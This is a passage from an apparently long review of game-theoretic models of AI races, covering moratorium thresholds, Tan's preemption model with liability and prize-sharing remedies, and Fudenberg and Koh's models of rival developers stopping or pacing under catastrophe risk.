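In this model, the two states' chances of winning add up to one even when both pause, so one of them still builds superintelligence, and builds it safely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead assumes that nobody builds it during a mutual pause and that both sides get 0. A state that builds alone is certain to win, so whether it builds depends on the chance of doom and on how bad doom is compared with how good winning is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable once the chance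 of doom is above 10 percent. At the 15 percent that Roussel and his co-authors use, doom would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good for a mutual pause to be stable, instead of 1.59 times.

According to the post, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect this switch, since a state can't lose to a rival that has paused. It does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose winning is worth 10, doom is worth −90, the chance of doom is 20 percent, and two states that both build are equally likely to win. If a rival's safe victory is worth −10, a state should pause when it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will. If a rival's safe victory is worth −100, it has to be more than 81 percent sure.

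### Is the perceived risk rising?

Governments act on the risk they perceive, and Roussel and his co-authors argue that perceived risk is rising towards the level at which a moratorium would benefit countries. They cite the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement two months later in which leading researchers and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Twenty-eight countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and Britain, the United States and others set up AI safety institutes.

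This is good evidence of concern but weak evidence that *C* has risen far enough. The polls are mostly single surveys with different questions, so they don't establish a trend. They also don't measure how a government weighs a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Founding an institute to study a danger is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead.

The perceived value of winning may also have risen, which would raise the thresholds. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's claim in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

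The 15 percent risk is also a judgement. In the surveys the preprint cites, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts for extinction were often around 5 percent. A government that put the risk at 1 percent but expected the same boost from racing would keep to a mutual pause only if it thought the harm from a catastrophe was at least about 38 times the benefit of winning.

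### The case for racing and a reply

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and a rival is already racing or probably will. If all four are true, a rival's victory is itself a disaster, perhaps a permanent one. Advocates add that alignment research needs advanced systems to study, so slowing down would delay safety as well. Some also doubt that restraint could be enforced, including one quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* who thinks enforcing compliance with any treaty would be almost impossible.

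Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for would also make the race extremely dangerous. For example, a state about to be dominated by a rival has a reason to attack first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop this kind of reply by starting with payoffs that favour racing and changing them one at a time. The table gives one country's payoff in each situation.

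| Argument added | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. The last row is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which each country does best if both show restraint and worst if it alone does.

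Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make AI development more dangerous. Even if alignment were solved, the risks of misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems would remain. Addressing them would require new laws and international agreements, which take time that a race would not allow. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaced it.

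This argument doesn't change the type of game in their table, because they subtract the extra danger only when both countries race. That seems to make racing look too attractive. A country that races alone also endangers itself, and in the RAND example the penalty for racing alone made mutual restraint stable. If they had also subtracted more than 1 from the payoff for racing alone, the result would have been a coordination game, without any doubts about dominance.

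The doubts about whether winning would bring dominance are less certain. Dominance may require a very large lead, and a rival could shrink that lead by stealing the winner's model or sabotaging its data centres. A period in which AI rapidly improves itself might still produce a large enough lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a period would also make it more likely that no human controls the resulting AI. That risk lowers the value of winning, but a government confident in its own engineers may not be persuaded.

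On enforcement, the paper distinguishes verification, which shows whether a rival is complying, from penalties, which make cheating less attractive. In a stag hunt, verification could be enough in principle, since neither country gains by cheating on a partner that complies. If the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, penalties are also necessary, and the paper acknowledges that few concrete proposals exist.

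Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even in the last row of their table, and the paper takes no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. It calls such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In 2025 its authors did not think an AGI race had begun, and Rendall and his co-authors wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The case against racing depends heavily on that view of China, because under the table's payoffs a country should race if its rival is already racing.

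### When the two sides judge the risk differently

Abraham and her co-authors assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. Suppose instead that, in the RAND example, country 1 puts the catastrophe cost at 40 and country 2 at 10. Country 2 races whatever country 1 does. If country 1 knows this, it races too, because it expects a payoff of 20 from racing and −4 from restraint. The less worried country therefore decides the outcome, and further evidence of danger helps only if it reaches that country's government.

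Mutual restraint can fail even when both countries put the cost at 40. Each will hold back only if it is at least 60 percent sure that the other will too. If each sees an even chance that the other's estimate is only 10, both race, even though both believe the danger justifies restraint. This is why the RAND report calls for common knowledge of the risks, which means that each side knows the other's assessment and knows that its own is known. A government can't create this knowledge just by announcing its fears, because a country that only wanted its rival to slow down would announce the same thing.

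The two sides may also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capability is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and they worry that two states might go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. In the moratorium model, the greater danger is that both states think they are behind. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause at *C* = 2. But if each wrongly believes its rival leads by 0.1, the threshold for both rises to 2.79, and both race.

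## Preemption: investing early for fear of coming second

Under the usual theory of investment, waiting should be especially valuable for AGI that might cause a global catastrophe, yet the United States and China are speeding up their work on it. Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, treats this as a puzzle in a paper released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026.

Tan's explanation is that waiting does not protect a country from the failure of its rival's AGI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, notes that a right to wait counts as a real option only if, among other things, the possible loss is bounded. The possible loss from a rival's AGI is not. In Weeds's patent race, firms also wait because they fear that investing will prompt a rival to invest. Tan removes this reason by assuming that the first country to deploy AGI leaves the other with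 almost nothing to compete for.

### Payoffs for the leader and the follower

Two governments compete to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The deploying country is the leader and the other is the follower. The chance that the AGI is aligned depends on the time *τ* spent on safety research before deployment:

*π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*)

Here *λ* is the speed of learning. If *λ* is 0.5 a year, the chance is 39 percent after one year, 63 percent after two and 80 percent after a little more than three. The remaining risk falls by the same proportion each year, so later years add less safety than early ones.

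An aligned AGI is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. A misaligned one costs each country *D*, the cost of ruin. The leader also pays *I* to deploy. The expected payoffs are therefore:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Tan derives three values of *V* from these payoffs. At the preemptive threshold, leading and following give the same payoff. The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves *V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). At the break-even threshold, the leader's payoff is zero, so *V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). At the planner's threshold, the two payoffs add up to zero. Their sum includes the whole prize, however the countries divide it, and the expected loss from ruin twice, so *V* = (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

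The table gives the thresholds for an investment of 1, an 80 percent chance of alignment and a follower's share of zero.

| Threshold | Ruin cost of 20 | Ruin cost of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive: leading is as good as following | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Break-even: leading is worth zero | 6.25 | 51.25 |
| Planner's: both payoffs sum to zero | 11.25 | 101.25 |

If AGI is worth 3 and ruin is a loss of 20, the leader expects 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6 and the follower expects −4. A country that thinks its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, accepting an expected loss to avoid a larger one. Tan calls the range between the preemptive and break-even thresholds the "suicide region". Firms in the crowded markets modelled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly race towards an AGI that they expect to make them worse off.

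Between 6.25 and 11.25, deployment benefits the leader but leaves the two countries worse off overall. The planner's threshold of 11.25 is too low if other countries are exposed, because Tan's planner counts only the two players. If ten other countries each stood to lose 20, the threshold would be 51.25.

### What a larger catastrophe changes

If the ruin cost is 200 instead of 20, leading at a value of 3 gives −38.6 and following gives −40. The difference is 1.4 either way, so the country still deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing.

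He adds, correctly, that a larger ruin cost widens the suicide region, but his Proposition 3 has a sign error. It defines the region's size as the preemptive threshold minus the break-even threshold, which is negative and falls as the ruin cost rises. The width is the break-even threshold minus the preemptive threshold, which is 5 in the example with a ruin cost of 20 and 50 with a ruin cost of 200. Countries deploy above 1.25 in both cases, so a larger ruin cost does not lead to more deployments. It only means that more of them have a negative expected value.

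In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk". His model supports a narrower claim, because a lower chance of alignment makes AGI less likely to deliver the prize and so raises the preemptive threshold. The threshold is 1.25 when the chance of alignment is 80 percent, 2 when it is 50 percent and 10 when it is 10 percent.

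### Unequal risks

The ruin cost cancels only when the leader's AGI and the rival's are equally likely to fail. Tan relaxes this assumption for a country that believes it is the safer developer. When the follower's share is zero, such a country gains an extra *D*(*π*_self − *π*_rival) from going first, which he calls the saviour premium. If the country believes its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 78 percent chance, the premium is 0.4 and the preemptive threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If it believes the rival's chance is 75 percent, the threshold falls to zero, and the country would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to keep the rival from deploying one.

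A higher ruin cost then speeds up the race. With a ruin cost of 200, the two-point difference between 80 and 78 percent is worth 4, more than enough to bring the threshold below zero. If each country believes it is the safer one, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

Tan does not discuss the opposite case, in which a larger catastrophe does deter a country that thinks its rival is more careful. If a country puts its own chance at 75 percent and its rival's at 80 percent, the same formula gives a preemptive threshold of about 2.7 with a ruin cost of 20, and about 14.7 with a ruin cost of 200.

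Delay can also make the risks unequal. Suppose a country that holds back is sure to lose, but its rival will take another year to deploy. At a learning speed of 0.5, the chance of failure falls during that year from 20 percent to about 12 percent. Ignoring discounting, the preemptive threshold rises from 1.25 to about 3.2 with a ruin cost of 20, and to about 21 with a ruin cost of 200. The cost of ruin therefore affects the decision whenever holding back gains time for safety research.

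### If both countries wait

The preemptive threshold compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, so it leaves out the case in which neither deploys. The full set of payoffs below assumes that each country gets zero in that case, and that AGI is again worth 3 with a ruin cost of 20. The last cell assumes that if both try to deploy at once, each is equally likely to become the leader.

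| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −4, −2.6 |
| **A deploys** | −2.6, −4 | −3.3, −3.3 |

This is a coordination game. Country A deploys if it expects B to deploy (−3.3 against −4) and waits if it expects B to wait (0 against −2.6). The same holds throughout the suicide region, because the region consists of the values at which leading has a negative payoff. A larger ruin cost therefore widens the range of values in which neither country gains by breaking a mutual wait. It also lowers the probability of B waiting at which A should wait, from just over 21 percent here to 2 percent with a ruin cost of 200.

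Tan could answer that mutual waiting will not last. Suppose both countries expect AGI's value to rise past 6.25, where deploying is profitable even against a patient rival. Each will want to deploy slightly before the other, which moves deployment back to when the value is 1.25, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model of technology adoption. Joint delay is possible in that model if the gain from preemption is small, but the gain is large in Tan's winner-takes-all race. This is a serious objection to the hope that mutual restraint will hold by itself.

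Tan's paper does not work through that argument, however. It models the value of AGI as a random process with a trend and a volatility, but neither appears in its three thresholds, which compare payoffs at a single moment. Tan acknowledges this and leaves it to later research to work out the best time to deploy and the value of the option to wait. Without those results, the model can't show how far the unravelling would go, which depends on how fast AGI's value and safety grow and on whether a country can respond to its rival.

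Because the option value is missing, the break-even threshold is also a low standard of caution. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a trend of 2 percent a year and a volatility of 20 percent, the threshold under the textbook formula for an investment option is about 2.7 times break-even. A single country with no rival and a fixed 80 percent chance of alignment would then wait until AGI was worth about 17, compared with 6.25 in Tan's model.

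### Does it matter that the race has started?

Tan says he leaves out mutual waiting because his game starts once the race is under way, when each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. In the RAND model, mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, but he says this describes countries that have yet to decide whether to race.

This makes the two models compatible, because a country in the RAND model also races against a rival that is certain to race, however large the catastrophe. But Tan sets out to explain why two countries would accelerate towards a danger they share, and his answer, that each does so because the other already is, assumes much of what he is trying to explain.

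A race that has started can also slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms already in a race that can pause and resume whenever they like. When the danger is high enough, pausing to let safety catch up is an equilibrium, and racing at full speed forever no longer is. Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result for firms that can stop only once. In a numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above that level, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds back, and above about 20 percent, one in which the leader does too.

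Tan's assumption fits the final days of a race, when a rival has a finished system and nobody can stop it, better than it fits the present, when governments are deciding on research, chips and power plants years before any such deployment. The model's only decision is whether to deploy, with no earlier stage in which a country chooses how fast to develop AGI.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

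Tan argues that nuclear deterrence is no reason for reassurance here. In his model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike succeeds with probability *π* and otherwise brings retaliation, with a loss of *D*. A country that does not strike gets a payoff of roughly zero because peace continues. The threshold for striking is (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, which rises with *D*.

This equals the break-even threshold for AGI when the follower's share is zero, and with the same numbers it is also 6.25. Tan assumes that when a country waits, its rival also waits in the nuclear standoff but deploys in the AGI race, and this accounts for the whole difference between the two cases. If the assumptions were swapped, a large catastrophe would deter the deployment of AGI but not a nuclear strike.

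He treats the rivals differently because a country with secure nuclear forces can retaliate, which discourages its rival from striking, whereas he expects the owner of an aligned AGI to be beyond retaliation. But in his formulas, the danger of misalignment hurts the leader just as retaliation does, even if the follower does nothing. Nuclear peace also depends on expectations. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives invented payoffs for a standoff in which a first strike weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. Each country gets 0 from peace and −2 from striking a peaceful rival, so neither wants to start a war. A country that expects an attack gets −4 if it also strikes and −5 if it refrains, so it strikes.

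### Making the leader pay

Tan rejects voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes changing them through liability and prize-sharing. Under liability, a regulator would make a developer deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. The money would be taken in advance because nobody would be left to collect a fine after an existential catastrophe. The developer would get the deposit back only after a safe deployment.

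In the example, a liability of 40, twice the ruin cost, raises the preemptive threshold to the planner's 11.25. An ordinary externality charge would be 20, the harm to the other country, because the leader already counts its own loss. Here the leader's own loss cancels out of its decision, so the liability has to replace both countries' losses. If the leader expected its rival to wait, a liability of 20 would be enough.

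Tan's text and equation give different rules for when the developer loses the deposit. In the text, a developer who deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits it, whether or not the AGI is misaligned. In the equation, the developer forfeits it only if the AGI is misaligned, which is how Tan arrives at a deposit of 40. Under the rule in the text, a deposit of 8 would have the same effect, because a certain loss of 8 equals the average loss from a 20 percent chance of losing 40. The smaller deposit would be easier to raise, but the scheme would then depend heavily on the quality of the certificate.

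Liability at the level Tan recommends delays deployment but doesn't remove the pressure to deploy at a loss. If AGI is worth 12, a leader facing a liability of 40 expects to lose 3.4 by deploying, including the liability, but would lose 4 as the follower. The leader now breaks even only if AGI is worth 16.25, so the range of values at which it would deploy at a loss is higher but just as wide. The planner no longer objects to these deployments, because the liability payment is a transfer between the two countries and they gain overall.

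Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is more useful for severe but survivable accidents, and notes that smaller deposits also help. In the example, a liability of 5 doubles the preemptive threshold to 2.5. He also argues that a developer can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause a survivable accident or an existential one, so a penalty for uncertified deployment should discourage both. These arguments leave open who would hold the deposits of two rival governments.

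### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause would give the follower a guaranteed share of the gains from aligned AGI. In the example, a share of 4/9 changes the preemptive threshold to 1/((1 − 8/9) × 0.8) = 11.25, which is the planner's threshold. The break-even threshold also rises to 11.25, because the leader now keeps only 5/9 of the prize. All three thresholds are then equal and the suicide region disappears, which liability alone did not achieve.

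The necessary share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse, and is already 49.4 percent when the ruin cost is 200. At exactly one half, no country ever prefers to lead, because the follower gets the same benefits without paying to deploy. Each country would then wait for the other, even when AGI was well worth deploying. Tan considers it sensible to set the share too high, because the losses from late deployment are finite and recoverable, unlike those from ruin.

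A bigger difficulty is that the winner might not share the prize. Tan expects the first AGI to give its owner complete dominance over the rival, which would then have no way to enforce the promise to share. If the loser kept enough power to enforce it, winning would bring less than complete dominance and the race would be less intense. Prize-sharing is therefore least reliable in the winner-takes-all race that Tan designed it for.

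### Monitoring and warning shots

Tan expects monitoring of computing hardware and independent audits to reduce preemption early in a race. A leader that can see its rival is years from deploying has no reason to preempt it, so it can wait at least until AGI is worth more than the break-even threshold. The ruin cost then affects the leader's decision again, as it does when both sides can wait. Near the end of the race, monitoring could encourage preemption, because a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may release an unfinished system first. Tan would combine monitoring with prize-sharing to reduce that temptation.

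He doubts that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would make governments more cautious. His examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a program that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Such an accident might raise governments' estimates of the ruin cost, but in his model a higher estimate doesn't change the preemptive threshold, and it makes any country that thinks itself safer than its rival move faster.

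This conclusion assumes that governments would learn from an accident only how damaging failure is. They would probably also learn that failure is more likely than they had thought. If both countries lowered their estimate of the chance of alignment from 80 to 40 percent, the preemptive threshold would double to 2.5. A higher estimate of the ruin cost would also reduce how much the countries must trust each other for both to wait. Tan acknowledges that a severe enough accident could lead governments to adopt liability or prize-sharing.

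## Rivals who can watch each other and stop

Fudenberg and Koh's model centres on rivals that can stop, show each other that they have stopped, and see each other stop, which countries in Tan's model cannot do. They released it in July 2026 and revised it in August. Two firms develop AI at the same fixed speed, and each chooses only when to stop. A firm that stops can't start again, because rebuilding its teams and infrastructure would cost too much. It keeps profiting from its existing system, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead.

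The players are two profit-maximising firms, not governments. While at least one firm is developing the technology, a catastrophe may permanently end both firms' profits. The more advanced firm alone determines the hazard rate, which never falls as the technology advances. The danger ends once both firms have stopped.

### How far two watchful firms go

A firm deciding whether to develop a little longer compares the yearly percentage by which development would raise its future profit with the hazard, which puts all of that profit at risk. If profit would grow by 20 percent a year and the hazard is 15 percent, the firm keeps developing. If the hazard is 25 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison, because it shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

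How much a firm's profit grows as it develops further can depend on how advanced its rival is. A firm level with its rival can still win much of the market, whereas a firm far ahead already has most of it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a more advanced rival never lowers the percentage by which further development raises a firm's profit. They first consider firms that see each other's decisions immediately and know each other to be rational, and derive two limits on how far the leading firm develops.

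The upper limit is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would stop even if it expected the rival to develop no further. That expectation is too optimistic while the rival is still developing, so a firm that would stop even then has no good reason to continue.

The proof works backwards from the end of the race. Suppose both firms have reached the upper limit and one of them stops. The other sees that its rival really is frozen, so it stops as well. A firm that stops at the limit can therefore count on ending the danger at once. Continuing would leave it worse off than stopping, even if its rival were frozen. So it stops, and no equilibrium goes past the limit. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, since each one that stops knows the rest will see it and follow. Mutual racing survived in the coordination game at the start because neither country could show its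 restraint before the other chose, as a firm can here.

The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist. The last firm to stop faces a rival at least as advanced as the monopolist's, so it has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist does. The firms can't stop together before the upper limit, because each would gain by letting the other stop and then going a little further. They either stop together at the upper limit or stop one after the other below it.

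### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and the formulas are Fudenberg and Koh's. Two firms divide a fixed prize of 1 a year. If one has developed for *x* years and the other for *y*, the first receives the share

e^(0.4*x*) / (e^(0.4*x*) + e^(0.4*y*))

This is a logit contest, a common type of contest success function. A one-year lead gives a firm 60 percent of the prize and a five-year lead gives it 88 percent. The hazard rate is 0.02 times the number of years the leading firm has developed, so it is 2 percent a year after one year and 20 percent after ten.

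A firm's profit grows at an annual rate of 0.4 times the share of the prize it does not yet have. For a firm level with its rival, that is 20 percent a year. The hazard reaches that rate after 10 years, which is the upper limit. A firm whose rival never started has 81 percent of the prize after 3.7 years. Its profit is then growing by 7.4 percent a year, the same as the hazard, so 3.7 years is the lower limit. The chance of a catastrophe within *t* years of development is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*²), or about 13 percent at the lower limit and 63 percent at the upper one.

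Both firms stop before year ten in this example. With a discount rate of 5 percent, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops after about 6.6 years and the other after about 7.7, when the chance of catastrophe has reached 45 percent. The first firm accepts a smaller share because stopping early makes its rival stop sooner than it otherwise would. The first firm's expected payoff is 5.6 and the second's is 7.3. If both had stopped at year ten, each would have had an expected payoff of 5.3.

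Both outcomes are far worse for the firms than not developing at all, which would have given each half the prize forever, worth 10. Because the prize is fixed, development only shifts shares between them and adds danger, so joint profit is highest with no advance. Even the lower limit of 3.7 years of development results from rivalry here, since a firm that already had the whole prize would not develop at all.

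Suppose instead that each year of a firm's own development also enlarges the prize it shares in by 5 percent. Joint profit is then highest if both firms stop after 2.5 years, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. But the upper limit rises to 12.5 years, with a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

Greater danger restrains these firms. If the hazard rises twice as fast, the upper limit in the fixed-prize example falls from ten years to five, and the chance of catastrophe by that point falls from 63 to 39 percent. The size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to go first for Tan's countries. The results differ because a firm in this model can make its rival stop by stopping itself.

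### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped is hurt both by its rival's growing lead and by the continuing hazard. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium, which makes catastrophe certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

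In the paper's numerical example, with the unit of time read as a year, racing for ever sustains itself only if news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other. The hazard rate is a constant 1, which means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's reduces it at 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If both firms stop now, each gets a payoff worth 10 years of current profit. If both race for ever, each gets 1.18 years' worth, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74. A firm that stops alone therefore risks losing 0.44 for the chance to gain up to 8.8.

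The critical delay is so long largely because the example assumes an extreme hazard. With a hazard rate of 0.55, it falls to six years. The example also breaks the paper's condition that the discount rate exceed the growth of profit when both firms race, but the numbers hold because the hazard also discounts the payoffs and keeps them finite. Racing for ever also requires a hazard that does not keep rising. In the fixed-prize example the hazard rises without limit, so eventually even a small chance that the rival will follow makes stopping worthwhile.

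Faster news rules out endless racing, but each firm still hopes the other will stop first, a situation economists call a war of attrition. It ends soon when news is quick. In the paper's example, with an average delay of one month, stopping second instead of first is worth about half a year's profit, while each year in which both hold out costs 7.5 years' profit, so less than a month of waiting uses up the whole gain from outlasting a rival. Once detection is fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

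### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever happens. Trust here is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can stop in two ways, which require different amounts of trust. One is to stop together on a date both expect. Each firm is then tempted to keep going until it learns that the other has really stopped. It loses little by waiting if the other has stopped, and avoids stopping alone if the other hasn't. When news arrives faster, a firm loses less by waiting, so stopping together requires more trust.

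Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other will follow. If the rival learns of the stop sooner, it can respond sooner, so the first firm needs less trust to stop. The table applies the paper's formulas to its example, for a firm that thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result with trust of 8.3% |
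|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Every equilibrium is a race for ever |
| 3 months | 29% | 6.3% | Two rational firms race for ever at most 56% of the time |

The rows match the paper's three zones of trust. In the low zone, rational firms never stop. In the middle zone, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. In the high zone, racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium, and the maximum probability that two rational firms never stop falls quickly as trust rises. With a three-month delay, that maximum is 56 percent when trust is 8.3 percent and 7 percent when trust is 20 percent.

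Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it helps. At this level of trust, cutting the delay below about 2.3 years eliminates the equilibrium in which both sides stop at once, and nothing replaces it until the delay is under about seven months. Agreements that have both sides stop on the same day are the most exposed to this problem.

The low trust figures offer little reassurance, because they again reflect a hazard so high that a racing firm has almost nothing to lose by stopping. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the trust needed to stop first, even with instant news, rises from 4.7 to 13 percent. The finding also concerns news about whether a rival has stopped, since the firms here already know how capable an active rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that learning a rival's capability can make a close race more dangerous.

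### Slowing down instead of stopping

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, so they can wait for safety research, unlike a firm that can only stop for good. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' maximum speed. Pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge, and it avoids all danger.

An example with invented numbers shows when firms will pace. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 40 percent and cuts its rival's by 20 percent, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 20 percentage points of annual profit growth. If both pace, each gets 10 points back because its rival's slower development cuts its profit by less, so the net sacrifice is 10 points.

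These two sacrifices are the cutoffs in the paper's first theorem, which covers equilibria where each firm's speed depends only on the current state of the race. Suppose the firms start level with safety and face a constant hazard whenever they get ahead of it. If the hazard is below 10 percent a year, permanent racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Between 10 and 20 percent, both are equilibria. Above 20 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. If the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, the theorem uses the constant hazard that would give permanent racing the same value.

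Faster safety research makes pacing less of a sacrifice. If safety advances at three quarters of the maximum speed, the hazard cutoffs fall to 5 and 10 percent. Permanent racing is then no longer possible at a hazard of 12 percent, where either outcome was possible before.

A firm that is ahead has to give up its lead before joint pacing can begin. It holds back while the follower catches up at full speed, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader will do this only if safety is not too far behind, because waiting for safety to catch up means losing growth and staying in danger in the meantime. If safety is too far behind, the leader races forever, so restraint that would have worked early in a race may no longer be possible later.

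Firms that remember past behaviour can also sustain pacing by threatening to race for ever after any breach. If the hazard is at or below the upper cutoff, this works if and only if both firms value permanent pacing at least as much as permanent racing. But under some conditions, two firms that are patient enough can both earn more by taking turns developing beyond what safety allows than by pacing.

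The paper then assumes that a firm keeps its newest system internal for a fixed period, so its rival sees the system only on deployment. In the paper's example, a firm that secretly accelerates when this lag is one year gains half a year's development before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With a discount rate of 30 percent, the paper's formula implies that pacing can hold with a lag of up to about six months when the hazard is 11 percent, and up to about three years when it is 15 percent. Pacing can hold with any lag when the hazard is 20 percent or more, and can't hold at all when it is below 10 percent.

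In this model, a shorter detection lag never undermines pacing, because neither firm doubts that the other is rational. The harm from faster detection in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on that doubt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies so that rivals learn of internal progress before deployment. This would reduce the lag, but a firm that suspected its rival would race regardless of the consequences would still not know the rival's intentions.

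### Restarts, extra rivals and disputed danger

The backward reasoning in Fudenberg and Koh's model works only if stopping is permanent. If a firm could restart, stopping would be closer to a promise, and Fudenberg and Koh note in the July version of their paper that threats to resume could support races that continue past the upper limit as well as races that end well before it. Permanence is an even stronger assumption for governments, because a state that closes a laboratory keeps its scientists and power plants, and a later government can reopen the laboratory.

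Their main model also assumes that stopping removes all the danger, which would be false if the systems already built remained dangerous. The July version considers a hazard that stays at the highest level it has reached. A firm then bears the existing danger whether or not it stops, so it weighs the gain from continuing only against the additional danger. In the fixed-prize example with a 5 percent discount rate, two firms that are level have reason to hold back during the first 2.5 years. After that, each gains by continuing, because the existing danger has left it with less future to protect. In this version, a uniformly higher hazard prolongs the race instead of shortening it.

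With more than two players, the upper limit still exists but changes. In a logit contest among five equal firms, each starts with a fifth of the prize, so it has more to win than in a two-firm contest. This raises the limit from 10 years to 16, and the chance of catastrophe at the limit from 63 to 92 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous, but in Polborn's model extra players reduce recklessness. Trust also becomes harder, because a firm that is 90 percent sure of each of four rivals, judged independently, is only 66 percent sure of all four.

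The firms in these models don't have to learn how dangerous AI is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't know at what level disaster will strike, but they agree on the hazard rate at every level. Suppose one firm in the fixed-prize example thinks the hazard is half as large as its rival does. If the rival stops at year ten, the more optimistic firm continues for about two more years. The rival's stopping then no longer ends the danger immediately, so the argument for the upper limit fails.

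An unknown hazard can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may rush to deploy when moving first gives them an advantage, but may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments at no risk to themselves. The motive to delay is much weaker if a rival's failed experiment would destroy everyone.

Detecting a breach helps a country only if it still has time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) therefore subtracts the time it takes to put a response into effect from the time available for catching up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm can respond as soon as it receives the news.

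## Calibrated models of pace and catastrophe

The worked examples so far have mostly used invented numbers. To calibrate a model, the modeller picks target values, such as how long a race lasts, and sets the parameters so that the model reproduces them. A calibrated model can show whether a mechanism is strong enough to produce the targets and which assumptions matter most. It can't show that the mechanism is the real cause, because a different model could reproduce the same targets. Its results are also no more reliable than the targets.

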